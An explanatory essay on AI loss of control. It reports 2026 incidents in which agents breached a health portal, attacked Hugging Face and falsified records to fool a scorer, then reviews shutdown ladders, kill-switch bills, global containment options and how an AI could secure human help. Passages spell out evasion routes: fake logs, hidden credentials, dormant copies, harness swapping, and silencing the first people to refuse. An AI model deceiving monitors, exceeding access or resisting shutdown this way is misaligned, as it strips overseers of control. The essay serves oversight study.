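OpenAI took at least 29 days to pass on what it knew about the portal. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more facts first. He said it had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, although he described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is investigating why its systems missed the breach.

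Once people knew what they were dealing with, they acted fairly fast. OpenAI started containment within about a day of the July 19 alert, and Services Australia took its portal down four days after reading the email. But these cases don't show that containing agents is easy. The Medicare agent doesn't seem to have kept any access, so taking the portal offline closed a weakness rather than stopping an intruder. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped running early on July 12, before the company cut them off, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. OpenAI also took a long time to find every copy on computers it controlled. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, then found another version still running on July 29.

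### What if the AI were hiding?

These agents were not very good at hiding, and mostly didn't try to. They overloaded an internal service until it failed, and they left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. They took about 17,600 recorded actions against Hugging Face alone, most of which achieved nothing.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. This shows that agents can conceal their behaviour without being asked to, but it does not show how well they could deceive human investigators. The 7% also includes only detected falsifications. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had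 to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The known cases are a biased sample for the same reason. The agent entered the Medicare portal three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI found out only because the attack was more conspicuous and led it to investigate. Its review covered billions of agent runs. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day on having AI models search about 50 petabytes of data. These figures don't show how many incidents the search has missed. An AI that deliberately hid its actions and did it well would not appear in the record, so the clumsiness of the agents found so far is weak evidence that all dangerous AI would be clumsy.

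There are reasons not to be too pessimistic. An AI that wants to stay hidden has to avoid conspicuous actions, which makes it hard to gather money, computers or allies. Some of the delay also occurred because OpenAI had left safeguards switched off. The company later ran the monitoring system from its public products on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company ran this test itself, with hindsight, on agents that weren't trying to evade that particular monitor. Still, the result suggests that better monitoring could have shortened the delay considerably, at least for agents like these.

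### Who did it?

People who detect an attack may still not know who is behind it. When Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, it knew that an AI system had carried it out but not which model or whose it was. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Connecting the attack to OpenAI took a week after it ended, even though both companies were American and willing to compare evidence. Governments that suspected each other of an attack would probably find it much harder to identify the source.

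*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise about this problem that RAND ran four times in 2025. Each session lasted two hours and had different participants, who played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials or staff, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

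The game opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The participants must advise the president without knowing who is responsible. When they meet again, a week later in the story, the government has traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories.

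In every run, participants most wanted to know who was responsible, because the best responses to different culprits conflicted. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that would call for a forceful response, meant to stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue AI agents were responsible, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States would find it very hard to mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week.

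Some simple algebra shows how sure officials would need to be. Let *p* be the probability that a foreign state is responsible. Let *a* be the harm done by treating a state's attack as a rogue AI, and *b* the harm done by treating a rogue AI as a state's attack. Confronting the state is then the better choice only if

*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, which is the same as *p* > *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, officials need to be more than 50% sure. If a mistaken confrontation is four times as bad as the opposite mistake, they need to be more than 80% sure. Two officials could agree on all the evidence and still give opposite advice because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be. A misaligned AI would have a reason to encourage governments to suspect one another, since that would give it more time.

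Participants also worried about further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more would come would push them to respond more aggressively. This is dangerous when attribution is slow, because officials are under the most pressure to respond forcefully at the point when they know least about who attacked them.

One option is to start with measures that are useful whoever the attacker is, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret responses. Participants suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

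But participants soon found that they didn't know how to carry out these measures. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, doubted that the government could shut down selected systems at short notice, and couldn't estimate what the shutdowns would do to the economy. In one run, they pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that officials would need to coordinate. Some thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the response. Many participants thought that an effective response to agents as widespread as those in the second half might be nearly impossible.

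That pessimism is partly due to the scenario, in which Smith and colleagues let the agents spread around the world before the participants could do anything about them. But the exercise also made the participants' task too easy in another way, because the attack was impossible to miss and someone told them a week later who was behind it. So although the exercise is good evidence of what experienced people would want to know in such a crisis, we can infer little from it about whether they would find out in time.

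### Preparing to act sooner

Somani and colleagues at RAND made recommendations for such emergencies almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face. They want governments and AI developers to agree on what counts as loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and to share more information, including about who is using large amounts of computing power. They recommend that developers decide in advance how staff should escalate warnings, and practise escalating them. They think governments should consider making developers report incidents, and should protect employees who raise concerns. They also recommend preparing containment measures that people can use quickly and adapt to the situation.

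The two incidents make several of these recommendations look sensible. If OpenAI had decided beforehand to stop a test immediately when agents crossed a network boundary, the on-call staff of June 27 wouldn't have had to judge whether to stop a valuable one. OpenAI has since promised something similar, with defined severity levels and clear rules about who can pause or end a run. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company has also promised to notify affected parties immediately.

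A legal duty to report could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI waited before emailing Services Australia, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI itself knew. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. That could reveal more incidents. But both proposals rely on a developer that keeps records and can search them. Somani and colleagues note that people can modify and run openly available models with little oversight, and then there might be no company to search the logs or report an incident.

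Australia's government set up a taskforce to review whether its procedures suit incidents caused by AI. It also considered mandatory reporting, which OpenAI said it would welcome. By late November 2026, the government was planning dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

Faster reporting will help only if the reports reach people who understand them. Services Australia treated the breach as a routine cybersecurity problem and rated its impact as low. On September 19, eight days after the agency first read OpenAI's email, someone from the minister's office asked the agency's head of information security whether he had involved the country's AI Safety Institute. He had not, and offered to contact it the following week.

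## Can a misaligned AI be switched off once it is running?

An AI program runs only while a computer executes it, so people who have noticed a misaligned AI and agreed to stop it can do so without its cooperation by taking away the computer. Ordering it to stop is less reliable. Fortune (2026) describes an AI agent that began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that agents behave. It ignored her repeated instructions to stop, and she had to cut it off herself.

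Yue knew where her agent was running and could reach it. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist quoted in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, thinks an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice when an operator fully controls a centralised system. He thinks it would be much harder if AI programs had permission to act on other software and machines. How hard a shutdown is depends mostly on how far the AI has spread and who controls the computers it is using.

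### A system on known machines

Stopping an AI in a single building could be "trivially easy", according to Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. Somebody could pull a plug or block its internet access. The physical act may well be easy, but somebody with the authority and access still has to do it in time.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines how shutting down a running AI would work in the United States. It arranges the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

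| Rung | Who has to act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the AI and detect the problem | The developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
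| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force other companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | A single missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the grid power | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

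Their example is an agent run by a mid-sized firm. The firm licenses a leading developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut it down. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list to cancel. It also begins extracting payments that look like consulting fees. Throughout, it gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

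The first three rungs have therefore failed before anyone knows there is an emergency. The data centre operator could still switch off the machines, but it would be cutting off a paying customer whose records look normal, so it might reasonably ask for a court order first. The agent would keep running while the court decided whether to grant one.

Colgan and colleagues think that if private firms don't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, and that the electricity grid is at best a weak backstop. They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including several legal and institutional uncertainties. The authorities might not be able to find the building where the AI is running. On-site backup power might also keep it going, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would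 Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the US grid make no provision for disconnecting an industrial site urgently, let alone because a program running there is affecting people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

A backup generator runs until its fuel is gone, but a data centre with its own turbines may not need the grid at all. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its own sites, and that other companies are turning to nuclear reactors. The insurance broker Howden estimates that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power from such sources to keep expanding at the current rate without drawing more power from the grid. Cutting power to a site with gas turbines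 would mean cutting off its gas, which would involve another company and probably another set of laws.

A ladder with six rungs can give false comfort against an adversary that can make several rungs fail together. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of the first five rungs failed 30% of the time. If the failures were independent, all five would fail only about 0.2% of the time, and people would rarely need the sixth. But Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable AI could cause the failures itself, by falsifying the records that everyone relies on or by persuading the people who would order a shutdown. If one successful deception disabled all five rungs, and deception worked 30% of the time, all five would fail 30% of the time.

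Colgan and colleagues built this hypothetical example to show how each rung might fail. Real cases may be easier. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the agents in its own test, and could end the test once it understood what was happening. The legal obstacles would also matter less in a civilisational emergency, when officials might quickly disregard them. But however good the law is, a power cut won't stop an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Better law would help most when the AI can't move quickly and is dangerous, but not yet dangerous enough for officials to ignore the rules.

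### The kill-switch proposals of 2026

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use those means if a system was capable of catastrophic harm.

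Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that, under the bill, the company would carry out a government shutdown order and federal officials would check afterwards that it had. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company running them offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The government could act if an AI sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, or pursued a goal its developer never intended. It could also act if an AI's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so a company might first have to limit access to a model or disable one of its abilities.

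The triggers are broad. The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. This would include many faults that people could easily reverse. But a broad definition spares officials a long argument over whether an incident counts, and the requirement that orders be proportionate should limit the damage from overreaction.

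Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the fines at up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for a company that defies an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the higher fine would be ruinous. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its AI would take in more than the fine each day, so it might prefer to pay while contesting the order. The companies with the most capable systems are likely to be among the richest.

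Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. The July attack on Hugging Face supports him, since it was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But his objection applies to relying on emergency orders, not to making companies maintain an off switch that they could use themselves. Thierer also worries that companies would do only the legal minimum, which would create a false baseline of safety. That could happen, but it is hard to see why requiring a basic switch would stop a company from building a better one if it would otherwise have done so.

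A larger weakness is that the Act probably wouldn't help with the agent in the Brown example. The mid-sized firm would be unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the agent, and the original developer, which might well qualify, has no control over it. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The Act would make developers build the means to shut down their own models, so this criticism is a little unfair to it. But the criticism does apply to the lower half of the ladder, because the Act places its duties on companies that operate AI models, not on data centres or electricity utilities.

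A kill switch also has to work on a system that resists shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* notes that clever models might copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people have already caught models trying all three. A company could pass an audit with a switch that works on a cooperative model but fails in an emergency. Auditors would learn more by testing the switch on a model that was trying to stay on.

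By September 2026 the House bill had stalled, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* reports that a corresponding Senate proposal failed. Republican senator John Kennedy's separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require developers to maintain a shutdown mechanism but leave them in charge of using it. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. TechRadar reports that Democrats now control both houses, which may help Lieu, although his bill had a Republican co-sponsor and the main resistance came from some Senate Republicans.

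California has so far committed only to studying a kill switch for advanced AI systems. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to consider one and to draft a guide to AI safety. About two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch, according to The Indian Express. NDTV Profit reports that it is unclear whether company executives or regulators would have the authority to use California's switch.

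Companies have started building shutdown systems without waiting for a law. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI overhauled its response system, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully autonomous, with an AI "security guard" watching the other AIs. This could remove the hours that passed in July between the alert and OpenAI's shutdown. But shutdown would then depend on the monitor recognising a severe problem in a system that might be trying to fool it.

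### A system that has spread around the world

An AI that had copied itself to computers in many countries would be beyond the control of any single operator or court. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice about such a system. He assumes that the AI threatens people on a large scale and can keep running without human maintainers. He considers an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools because each might conceivably have a global effect.

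A nuclear weapon detonated at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes voltage surges in wires and circuits below and could be used to try to destroy the AI's computers or the power system that supplies them. Nobody knows how well this would work, and Vermeer concludes that it is probably impossible to find out without setting off a pulse. Much modern electronic equipment has some protection against surges, and a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field inside it about tenfold. Large data centres, the most likely targets, may be especially well shielded.

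The pulse would also be strong over only a small part of the area it reached, about 100,000 square kilometres for each detonation. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it would take

(150,000,000 × 0.1) ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

The choice of a tenth is arbitrary, and the number of detonations changes in proportion to it. Covering all the Earth's land would take about 1,500, while Vermeer estimates 50 to 100 for the contiguous United States. If people knew where the AI's computers were, they would need far fewer detonations, but they could also cut the power to those places instead, with much less harm and risk of war.

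The damage to humans would be enormous. A pulse that stopped the AI's computers could also cripple the electricity, communications and computing that people need to survive and to deal with whatever the AI did next. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, it might recover first. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. The plan would make sense only if the pulses disabled the right equipment, the United States had enough suitable weapons, the pulses harmed the AI more than humanity, and no other country could retaliate massively. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold.

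A less violent option is to shut down the internet to stop the AI from spreading further and coordinating its copies. One approach is for the companies that run the internet's backbone to stop directing traffic between networks. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based outside the United States. A capable AI might also find its own routes through smaller networks.

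Another approach is to turn off the domain name system, the directory that converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Vermeer considers this more feasible, because only 12 organisations run the system's central servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and use them directly. People rely on the names because numbers are hard to remember, so they would probably suffer more from the loss than the AI would.

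The most thorough approach is to physically disconnect the internet. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest would disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer thinks it could not be done in time to help.

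A partial shutdown could still help, particularly while the AI was spreading. Copying a large model means moving a lot of data, so slow connections would hinder it, but copies already in place could coordinate with short messages that need very little bandwidth. A partial shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of essential industries. Whichever approach people took, it would only contain the AI. They would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise the search without the internet.

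Vermeer's remaining option is to release AI tools with narrow abilities and little or no freedom to choose their goals. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto computers and use up processing power to keep it from the rogue AI. Another kind, a "hunter/killer", would spread through infected systems and remove the AI from them. This option would be the most targeted of the three but also the most speculative, since the tools would have to spread as fast as a sophisticated AI and withstand it. Vermin that used up a hospital's computing power would also harm the hospital, and a tool that spreads itself could itself escape control.

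The tool would also have to be capable and safe. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that a hunter/killer would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting. If he is right, a tool limited enough to be safe may be too weak for the job, and a strong enough one raises the same problem of trust as any other AI defender.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, and that it is therefore most important to prevent that situation. His analysis is preliminary and assumes difficult conditions. It leaves out local measures and doesn't count on other governments' help, so it shows how little one country could do alone and at short notice. Several countries that had prepared together might do better. He also assumes that the AI can keep running without human maintainers, which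 isn't true of any system today.

### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, asks how people should plan for a wider range of cases. He starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". People need a response plan for cases where regaining control is extremely costly. Where it is impossible, no response will help, so the only useful work is prevention.

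His plan for the costly cases targets five things the AI needs: data centres, networks, robots, production and electricity. This way, the plan doesn't depend entirely on finding every copy of the AI. An AI operating across the whole world would need all five, though it might survive in one region with only some of them. People could therefore stop a global system by cutting off any one of the five thoroughly enough, but they depend on most of them too.

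Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by how severe the incident is:

- Class 0 measures affect no more than a single facility, such as isolating one system or shutting one data centre.
- Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by closing groups of data centres or parts of the network.
- Class 2 measures shut down essential infrastructure such as electricity over a wide area, and would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

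He expects a sharp jump between Class 0 and Class 1. If closing one data centre can't stop an AI, it has probably spread widely, so closing two or three more is unlikely to be enough.

The right way to use these measures depends on whether an AI is resisting them. In an accidental loss of control, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, separating the systems stops the trouble. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for this, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. A breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected. If an AI is resisting, people should escalate in deliberate steps and keep each step in place until they have checked that it worked.

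Class 2 is where the plan is hardest to carry out. Gruetzemacher wants officials to be extremely confident before they order such a shutdown, and admits that they may not be able to reach that confidence quickly. Some algebra shows why he also recommends preparing society to live through one. Let *p* be the probability that the AI really will cause a catastrophe, *L* the harm of that catastrophe, and *C* the harm of the shutdown. If the shutdown would certainly prevent the catastrophe, it is the better choice when

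*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If the shutdown would do half as much harm as the catastrophe, officials would have to be more than 50% sure that the catastrophe would otherwise happen. If stocks of food and medicine and a sturdier power supply reduced the shutdown's harm to a tenth of the catastrophe's, just over 10% would be enough. Officials could then act much earlier, while the AI was weaker and the evidence was still poor. If the shutdown might fail, they would need to be surer.

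Restoring the power and the networks undoes containment if copies of the AI survive. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI expecting a shutdown might leave pieces of itself dormant on consumer devices and reassemble once restrictions eased. It would run slowly and inefficiently in this scattered form, but it might only have to do so until better computers came back. Keeping the restrictions permanently, or replacing the network and the computers entirely, would almost certainly work. He doubts that people would do either unless the incident had nearly ended humanity. If the contained AI stayed quiet, people would be tempted to switch everything back on.

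Gruetzemacher is more optimistic that preparation could make shutdown possible, though still damaging, in cases where it would otherwise be impossible. People could install physical controls for shutting down energy infrastructure quickly, and build robots whose hardware prevents them from acting without authorisation. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence can't get around, so people wouldn't have to outwit it. This is sensible, but much of the protection would depend on people following the rules around it, and the framework organises responses without showing that they would succeed. Gruetzemacher calls such measures politically tractable. They may be easier to agree on than a pause in AI development, but governments would still have to pay for large amounts of equipment to protect against something that has never happened.

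### Why large models are easier to find than malware

These plans become much easier if people know where the AI can run. Ordinary malware is hard to eradicate partly because it can be tiny and run on almost any computer. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist quoted by NDTV, says that if an AI spread a self-copying program like this, people would have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, "device by device by device".

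A large AI model is harder to hide than malware. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. To run at a useful speed, it needs all of that in fast memory, which would take more than a dozen AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most of the world's phones and laptops couldn't run it at all. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours, whereas copying a one-megabyte piece of malware would take less than a hundredth of a second.

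This narrows the search considerably, but a dozen or so chips can fit in a couple of servers, which would be easy to overlook in a large data centre. Two hours is also very quick compared with a court order. A large workforce of copies would be hard to hide, because it would need many such servers and the electricity to run them. An AI that stayed small enough to escape notice would give up much of the strength in numbers that makes Karnofsky's argument frightening.

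Specialised chips are also easier to track than ordinary computers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in the MIRI paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, regard computing power as the main point where governments could intervene, and they grade how ready the technology is for each measure. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and installing controls there that can switch chips off all get the top grade, which means that they face no technological obstacle. Chips that can report their own location and models that can run only on particular hardware get the lowest grade, because they lack even working prototypes. Tying models to particular hardware would be especially valuable against an escaped AI, since a stolen or copied model would be nearly useless anywhere else.

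Barnett and colleagues grade the technology, not governments' willingness to use it, so a high grade doesn't mean that anyone has put the measure in place. They warn that tracking chips will get harder if governments delay. Even a register of every future shipment would still not cover chips that are already in unknown hands.

Measures meant to prevent training may do little about a system that is already running. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years, during which chips that can train new models would be replaced with chips that can only run existing ones. An escaped AI could use the new chips too, because it doesn't need to train anything to keep running. But Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the chips could be made to run only approved models. That would help, because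 an unapproved escaped copy would have to find older chips.

These measures become less effective as models need less hardware to run. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer computers out of their monitoring, but accept that governments might have to include them if dangerous AI needed very little computing power or if advanced models had already spread. They give this kind of monitoring their lowest grade for readiness. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up four gigabytes and fits on many laptops. Such a model is much less capable than the largest ones today, but better methods keep increasing what a model of a given size can do. If the hardware needed for a given level of ability fell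 by two-thirds every year, a system that needs a hundred chips now could be matched by one running on about one chip after a little over four years.

Switching off one company's model won't necessarily stop an AI agent, because the agent's "harness", the software that gives a model its memory, tools and instructions, can connect to another company's model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, says that a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code, and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. This seems too strong, because a harness can't do anything without a capable model, and companies could refuse to serve it once they recognised it. An agent would be harder to stop if it could use a model that anyone may download. The replacement model may not share the misaligned goal if the first model acquired it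 in training, but a goal in the harness's instructions may survive the change.

If a small model did spread like malware, everything would depend on whether people could remove copies faster than it made them. Suppose the number of copies multiplies by *g* each week and people then find and remove a share *f* of them. The population shrinks only if

*g* × (1 − *f*) < 1, which is the same as *f* > 1 − 1 ÷ *g*.

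If the copies double once a week, people have to remove more than half of them every week. If they double every day, *g* is 128, and people have to remove more than 99.2% every week. An AI that needed rare chips could not keep up such growth for long, because it would run out of places to copy itself. One that ran on laptops might not run out, and switching off the laptops would also stop everything else people were using them for.

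Small models wouldn't necessarily be as dangerous as large ones. By the time a laptop could run a model as capable as today's best, defenders would probably have much stronger models in their data centres, and could use them to search for copies of an escaped model and fix the weaknesses that let those copies in. This would help defenders in a contest over computers, but much less if the escaped model could already do something irreversible.

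## Does an AI that acts through people depend on their consent?

An AI confined to computers would need help to do most irreversible things in the physical world. Somebody would have to sign for a delivery, repair a pump or carry out an order. This suggests a way to resist that needs no kill switch and no search for hidden copies, which is that people could decline to help. The argument goes like this:

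1. An AI without a body can act on the physical world only through people and the institutions they run.
2. People can refuse to help it.
3. So an AI without a body can do nothing in the physical world that people jointly oppose.

The first premise is too strong. Software already controls power stations, water pumps and bank accounts, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission. Robots could weaken the premise much further. But any long project that involves physical things still needs people, if only to keep the computers running, so the premise is close enough to true to accept for now.

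The second premise holds for people who know what they are helping with and can bear the consequences of refusing. Many helpers would meet neither condition. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be less reassuring than it seems, because a thousand people who could each refuse may still fail to coordinate.

### Power as obedience

Political writers have argued for centuries that tyrants depend on the cooperation of the people they rule. In the 1500s the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why so many people put up with a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands, like everyone else. He answered that the people themselves spy and fight for the tyrant, who would fall if they merely stopped supporting him. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1741 that governments rest on opinion, because force is always on the side of the governed.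 Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, built a theory of nonviolent resistance on this idea. His book *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) lists 198 methods of protest and resistance, many of which are ways to withdraw cooperation.

These writers are right that an order does nothing until somebody carries it out. A misaligned AI that had taken over a ministry would still need officials to make the payments and police to enforce the rules. It would depend on people more than La Boétie's tyrant did, because he had hands and it would not, and it couldn't count on the habits of loyalty that keep people obeying kings.

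But La Boétie and Hume also explained why tyrants last. La Boétie described a pyramid in which half a dozen people close to the tyrant profit from his rule, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand profit under the six hundred. Hume observed that a Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals as long as he kept the good opinion of his guards. A ruler may therefore need the consent of only a small minority, which is much cheaper to buy than everyone's.

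### A thousand helpers

Hume also noticed how hard it is for large groups to act together. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, he wrote, but a thousand can't, because each will try to leave the trouble and expense to the others. People working for a misaligned AI would face a similar problem, except that they might be willing to resist but afraid to go first.

Suppose an AI secretly runs a company whose 1,000 employees have all come to suspect that their project serves something terrible. Each would refuse to continue if at least 500 others refused, and that many refusals would end the project. But an employee who refuses alone loses her salary, and the AI replaces her within a week, so they all wait. The project continues even though none of the employees want it to, each is acting sensibly, and together they could stop it.

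Each employee's choice depends on what she expects the others to do. If she thinks each of the other 999 has a 45% chance of refusing, independently of the rest, then the probability that at least 500 will refuse is about 0.07%, and she stays at her desk. If she thinks each has a 55% chance, the probability rises to about 99.9%, and she walks out. Real people's decisions are not independent, so the change would be less abrupt, but a modest shift in expectations can still decide the outcome. This helps explain how the communist governments of Eastern Europe lasted four decades and then mostly collapsed within a few months in 1989.

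Employees also differ in how many others must refuse before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a change in one person's willingness to go first can change what a whole group does. In a company of 1,000, one employee might refuse whatever the others do, a second once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who will refuse once 999 have. The first refusal then sets off all the rest. But if the AI gives the first employee a raise, and she decides to wait until somebody else has refused, nobody refuses, although the other 999 are as willing as before. An AI that needs many people could therefore prevent a mass refusal by finding the few who would go first and dealing with them early. Reading the company's email would help it find them.

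People can avoid having to refuse alone by signing a pledge that takes effect only when, for example, 500 others have signed. If too few sign, no one is committed to anything. Trade unions do something similar when they ballot their members before a strike. But a pledge works only if people have time to organise and can communicate without the AI reading their messages or impersonating them.

People's leverage over an AI also depends on whether it can find other helpers. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, proves in a simple economic model that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group receives only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the work. The groups have leverage only if they control the supply jointly, or if one of them has something the AI can't get elsewhere. Ten engineers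 with rare skills might therefore be able to stop a project by refusing to work, even if a thousand drivers could not because they are easily replaced.

### Getting help without informed consent

The people an AI acts through often wouldn't think to refuse, because they wouldn't know there was anything to refuse. The simplest way to get their help is to pay them. A courier needs only an address and a fee, and few people ask who ultimately owns the company that pays them. An AI with money could hire people for ordinary jobs without lying about the work.

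An AI could also divide a harmful task into harmless parts. Most people who worked on the Manhattan Project watched dials, poured concrete or typed letters without knowing that they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The project still needed a core of scientists who understood the whole and approved of it, and any of them could have revealed it. An AI might do the work of that core itself, so that no human saw how the parts fitted together. The main protection is somebody whose job is to ask what the parts are for, such as a bank's compliance officer or a supplier who checks unusual orders.

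Threats work differently, because the helper knows what is happening and complies anyway. Willing allies also know, and they approve. Some people would help a misaligned AI out of greed or hatred of their government, or because they believed it deserved to rule. The peoples who fought beside Cortés had their own good reasons to want the Aztecs defeated. Such allies don't refute the consent argument, because its conclusion covers only what people "jointly oppose", and people don't jointly oppose something that some of them favour. But this means the argument gives no assurance that people are safe from an AI with willing allies.

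Deception and persuasion are the two methods for which there is now direct evidence from AI systems.

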